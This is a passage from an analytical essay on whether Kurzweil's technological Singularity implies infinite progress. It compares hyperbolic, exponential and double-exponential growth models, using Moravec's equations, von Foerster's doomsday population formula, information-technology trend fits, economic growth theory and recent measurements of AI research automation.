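If progress instead followed a hyperbola that became infinite in 2045, the horizon would move towards 2045 but never pass it, as long as people could foresee only a finite amount of progress. In this model, a horizon with a fixed date requires a finite-time singularity, so the objection that Kurzweil dismissed as irrelevant matters for his metaphor.

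A particular event could also determine where the horizon falls. For Vinge, that event is the arrival of minds greater than ours. In the online discussion *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and then necessarily soar past us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who was in the audience, asked why the Singularity would then wait until the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that the machines would need time to multiply, develop into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology. If he adopted Vinge's criterion, he would have a definite event, but it would come around 2030 rather than in the 2040s.

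Both men agreed in the chat that the view depends on the observer. Vinge credited Moravec with the observation that someone riding the curve of improving intellect would see no singularity, while someone with only human intellect might find the transition "pretty unknowable". Kurzweil said the same of black holes, where the horizon looks different from inside. This is correct, since a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its horizon. The Singularity would then be a break only for those who stayed unenhanced.

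Kurzweil nevertheless says a great deal about what comes after the Singularity. In the chat he said that by definition we cannot describe processes more intelligent than ourselves, but soon afterwards he described superintelligences as "transcendent servants" who would meet the needs of unenhanced people with a trivial part of their capacity. Vinge found this one of the more plausible scenarios, but said he was not convinced that any particular one was most likely. In the 2005 book Kurzweil goes further and predicts that after the Singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality, and that intelligence will eventually saturate the universe.

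Kurzweil defends this by saying that looking past the horizon is "difficult, although not impossible", just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. His defense is reasonable, but physicists have a well-tested theory to reason with, and nobody has a comparable theory of what superintelligent beings would want. The more confident he is about life after 2045, the less the metaphor of a horizon applies.

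In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky separated the idea that technology follows smooth curves, and is therefore predictable, from the "event horizon" idea. The Alignment Forum associates Kurzweil with the first and Vinge with the second. Kurzweil needs both, and they can be combined, since one might forecast the price of computing in 2045 without knowing what people or machines will do with it. But that forecast covers only computing, where the curve is smooth and no date stands out.

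### Who thinks progress becomes infinite?

Sandberg's list of nine meanings helps to show whom the objection affects.

| Meaning of "singularity" | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |
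| Superintelligence | Minds greater than human ones emerge | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | New forms of organization take over | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection leads to a crisis | Sornette, West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Modis, the Extropian FAQ |
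| Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinite in a finite time | Few, if any |

Only the last meaning requires an actual infinity. Sandberg mentions one possible exception to "few, if any", the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Even in that scenario, the inhabitants would never experience reaching the end. The objection therefore refutes a view that almost no one holds.

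The objection has more force against the way Kurzweil combines two of the other meanings of "singularity". His data and his date fit accelerating change, which is where Sandberg classifies him, but he explains the name in terms of a prediction horizon. The objection is right that exponential growth in the data does not imply such a horizon without a further assumption about what people can understand and when their understanding will fail.

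An S-curve has a special date of its own, the inflexion point at its midpoint, where growth is fastest and stops accelerating. Sandberg attributes this meaning of "singularity" to Theodore Modis, among others. Modis is the physicist whose clusters of historical milestones Kurzweil used in one of his charts. Kurzweil expects progress to keep accelerating, so he has to choose a turning point rather than derive one from the curve, as people who expect progress to level off can.

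## Could AI that improves AI grow faster than exponentially?

In 1999 Hans Moravec asked what would happen to Moore's law if computers did the work of improving computers. His equations and Kurzweil's reply show that a small change in assumptions can turn exponential growth into growth with a singularity.

### Moravec's equations and Kurzweil's reply

Let W be the world's knowledge and V the power of its computers. Moravec assumed that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so V = e^W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = e^t, an ordinary exponential.

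If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = V. Because V = e^W, dV/dt = V², which is hyperbolic growth. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises towards zero, so computing power becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec also let people and computers add knowledge together, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). This curve is less than 1 percent above the exponential e^t five units of time before the singularity, and 58 percent above it one unit before. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with a singularity following it.

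Kurzweil replied that he found it hard to justify a growth rate for knowledge proportional to a power of knowledge greater than one. He thought the benefit of more computing might rise only with the logarithm of the amount of computing. On the internet, for example, doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served but makes the network only slightly more valuable to each of them. He preferred the equation dk/dt = k(1 + log k), where k is knowledge. If k starts at 1, the solution is e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential with no singularity.

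Kurzweil's equation only narrowly avoids a singularity. Squaring its logarithm changes the solution to e^(tan t), which goes to infinity at t = 1.57. At t = 1 this curve is still lower than Kurzweil's, at 4.7 against 5.6, but by t = 1.5 it has reached 1.3 million, while Kurzweil's has reached 33.

Sandberg also faults Kurzweil for assuming that the resources for computing grow at a steady exponential rate, unaffected by the knowledge that computing produces. This assumption gives Kurzweil a double exponential. If more knowledge also brought in more resources, his equations would have a finite-time singularity.

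Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) note in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* that the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book derives hyperbolic formulas but dismisses them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. They think this is a misunderstanding, and they are right about the logic. Because knowledge can't be infinite, a hyperbolic model must fail at some point, but that is no reason to expect double exponential growth until then.

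### Why early data barely separate the curves

Moravec came to think that V = e^W was too optimistic, and showed that much weaker feedback also produces a singularity. His general case is dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). If x starts at 1, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. When n = 1, the curve is an ordinary hyperbola, and as n increases it gets closer to an exponential. When n = 10, for example, dx/dt = x^1.1.

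| Time | dx/dt = x^0.9 | dx/dt = x (exponential) | dx/dt = x^1.1 (n = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

At t = 1, when each quantity has nearly tripled, the n = 10 curve is less than 6 percent above the exponential. Few historical measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect that difference. By t = 5 the curve is about seven times as high as the exponential, but half the time to the singularity has passed.

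### The population formula

The best-known test of a hyperbola against later events is the forecast of world population in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). The paper argued that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle because they compete for food, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might make life easier and grow faster.

Von Foerster and his coauthors fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In their formula, population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99th power of the number of years left before "doomsday". The typical error was about 7 percent. The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster chose the exact day, 13 November, because it was his birthday.

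Under this formula, the population always doubles in about half the time that remains. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that the doubling time would have had to fall to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. The formula gives about 17 billion people for 2016, when the actual population was about 7.5 billion. It gives an infinite population for 13 November 2026, when the actual population is projected to be roughly 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

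Population began to fall behind the formula only around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026). But the link between population size and growth rate, on which the formula depends, had weakened in the mid-1960s, according to TechSpot. For almost 30 years, then, the formula's totals looked right even though larger populations no longer grew at faster rates. According to the mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, population took 121 years to grow from one to two billion, 48 years from two to four billion, and another 48 from four to eight billion. The last two doubling times are equal, as they would be in exponential growth.

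In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, and the rate has since halved.

Better data also show that past population growth did not follow a single hyperbola. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Until about 1700, the best curve has the same form as Moravec's mixture of people and computers, nearly exponential at first and hyperbolic later, with a singularity in the year 3130. Growth from 1700 to 2000 was much faster, and the curve for that period has its singularity in 2030. Even with perfect data, a forecast made in 1700 would have placed the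 singularity eleven centuries later than the 1700 to 2000 fit does, because the Industrial Revolution had not yet happened.

After 2000, world population departs from the hyperbola. Yakovenko expects it to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. That looks too low because the projection for November 2026 is already higher, though that projection may come from a slightly different count. Hart cites a peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

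A model may fit the data well and still leave the date of the singularity uncertain. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic output both pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. When they set the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050 instead, the model still fitted the population data with only a modest change in the exponent.

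### Information technology and milestones

Population is a poor stand-in for computing, which Kurzweil's forecast depends on. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines computing more directly, using six data series on storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, some of them adjusted for cost. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century.

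They fitted a family of curves whose shape is determined by one parameter. The curve is exponential when the parameter is zero, and when it is negative, the doubling time shrinks until the curve reaches a singularity. The parameter was negative in all six series, and its difference from zero was statistically significant. A single exponential does not describe the history of information technology, so Kurzweil's critics may have been too quick to accept his description of the growth as exponential.

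The same data do not establish that the growth is hyperbolic. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two exponentials joined at a break. Compared with the hyperbola, the two-piece curve scored better in five of the six series and the double exponential scored worse in four, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. The margins of error on the singularity dates were too wide for the dates to be informative. Curves that agreed closely over a century of data diverged widely when extrapolated by a few decades.

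Singularity dates based on lists of historical milestones are more precise but rest on weaker evidence. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted hyperbolas to two such lists. He got a singularity in 2029 from the list Kurzweil took from Modis, and in 2027 from one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The fits were extremely close, but both lists were compiled by people looking back from the present, so they have the same selection problems as the "Countdown to Singularity" chart. Korotayev expects acceleration to give way to a slowdown around those dates.

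Modis had fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data, with the present near its midpoint, and Kurzweil had interpreted it as showing a rate of change that doubles every decade. If three people can fit a hyperbola, an S-curve and an exponential to similar milestones, we can't use the milestones to tell which curve we are on. Sandberg also mentions a formula for major shifts in human thought that converges on 2053 but is based on only five data points.

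### What economists require for a singularity

A theory of why growth accelerates can be more useful than a curve, because we can use it to decide what to watch. In the simplest theory in Sandberg's survey, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to a power φ. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Sandberg observes that economists tend to choose equations that exclude explosive growth, and thinks they take this too far.

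Foresight Institute holds that positive feedback loops produce exponentials, not singularities. This is correct when the feedback is proportional, as in a nuclear explosion, but false when there are increasing returns. If a better AI could find improvements that were harder for its predecessors to find, and find them sooner, the feedback might be more than proportional.

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model shows how increasing returns could arise without machines. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income stays at subsistence level because population rises to absorb every gain. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's law again. The model stopped holding when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children. AI could restore that link, since a company can turn extra income into more AI researchers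 by buying chips. Robin Hanson, also an economist, made a related point in an early model of machine labor, noting that factories can build machines to meet demand, while people take years to grow up.

A fuller model in Sandberg's survey keeps the human population fixed and lets capital, including machines, do part of the research. Better technology raises output, part of that output is invested in new capital, and the extra capital speeds up research. The exponent β measures how strongly extra capital speeds up research, and θ measures how strongly past discoveries do. Growth reaches a singularity if β + θ is greater than 1. For example, β = 0.5 and θ = 0.6 are enough together, though neither would be alone.

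In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones generalize this condition and distinguish two kinds of explosion. If machines take over all production of goods while technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. If machines also take over research, output can become infinite in a finite time. Their main doubt concerns tasks that are essential but hard to improve. As everything else becomes cheap, these tasks absorb most of the spending and limit how fast the whole economy grows.

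William Nordhaus argues in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, growth accelerates as computing gets cheaper. If not, the scarce inputs limit growth. His tests on economic data suggested that a singularity was not near, but most of those data come from before AI could do much skilled work.

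Hanson described two million years of economic output as three exponential stages, hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Neither a single exponential nor a hyperbola fitted as well. If each new stage sped up growth by the same factor and lasted for a similar number of doublings, infinitely many stages would still fit into a finite time. Foresight Institute avoids this by assuming that the jumps in growth get smaller, and expects the next one to cut the economy's doubling time to about a year.

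### Would AI research sustain itself?

The case most discussed since 2025 is an explosion driven by software alone. AI systems improve the algorithms that run on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which find further improvements. But ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose software efficiency is proportional to C^r, where C is all research done so far, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency. Doubling C makes software 2.14 times as efficient if r is 1.1, but only 1.87 times if r is 0.9. Total research then grows according to dC/dt = C^r. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and slower than exponential if r is below 1, as the table of Moravec's example shows for 1.1 and 0.9. A fairly small error in measuring r can therefore change the forecast from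 one kind of growth to the other.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed estimates of r from the history of several kinds of software and judged that r could well be above 1. These estimates come from a period when human researchers did the work and computing power was growing quickly. If part of the progress came from larger experiments, r is lower for AI researchers who have to share a fixed number of chips.

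The most serious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. In the extreme case, where every idea needs an experiment and all the chips are already in use, extra AI researchers add nothing and research accumulates at a constant rate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to estimate how far research labor can replace computing. The two were good substitutes in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for the growing amount of computing that frontier experiments need. The whole argument depends on whether labor can replace computing, and the data do not yet settle this.

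AI could ease the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks and a fixed coding agent to run the experiments it designed. The model's experiments used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

### Are doubling times shrinking now?

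Growth, however fast, is superexponential only if its doubling time keeps falling. If r were 1.1, each doubling of total research would take about 7 percent less time than the one before, so it would take ten doublings for the doubling time to halve.

The efficiency measured in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is only three or four doublings, too few to tell whether the doubling time is constant or falls by 7 percent with each doubling.

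In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR measured how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI model completes half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months among models from 2024 onward. The shorter doubling time is some evidence for superexponential growth, but a single switch in 2024 from one exponential to a faster one would look much the same. Task length also doesn't measure research output. A model that never lost track of its work could complete tasks of any length, so this measure could become infinite while research speed was still finite.

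Growth in AI hardware, by contrast, has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That lengthens the doubling time from under five months to about nine, which is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic growth in hardware. A faster feedback loop would therefore depend more on software.

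### What physics allows

No measured quantity of this kind will become infinite. Sandberg notes that a civilization expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. Information is limited too, since a sphere with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one meter can hold at most around 10^43 bits. That limit is so far above present technology that it is little help in predicting the next few decades.

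Rising costs may limit growth much sooner. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a chip factory doubles every three years. Growth near such a limit could resemble a model of city growth in Sandberg's survey, in which cities grow hyperbolically until resources run short, and then collapse unless an innovation raises the limit. Each innovation has to come sooner than the last, so growth can follow a hyperbola on average for a long time and still end well before the singularity. On the n = 10 curve, a process that stopped at t = 9 would already have grown ten-billion-fold.
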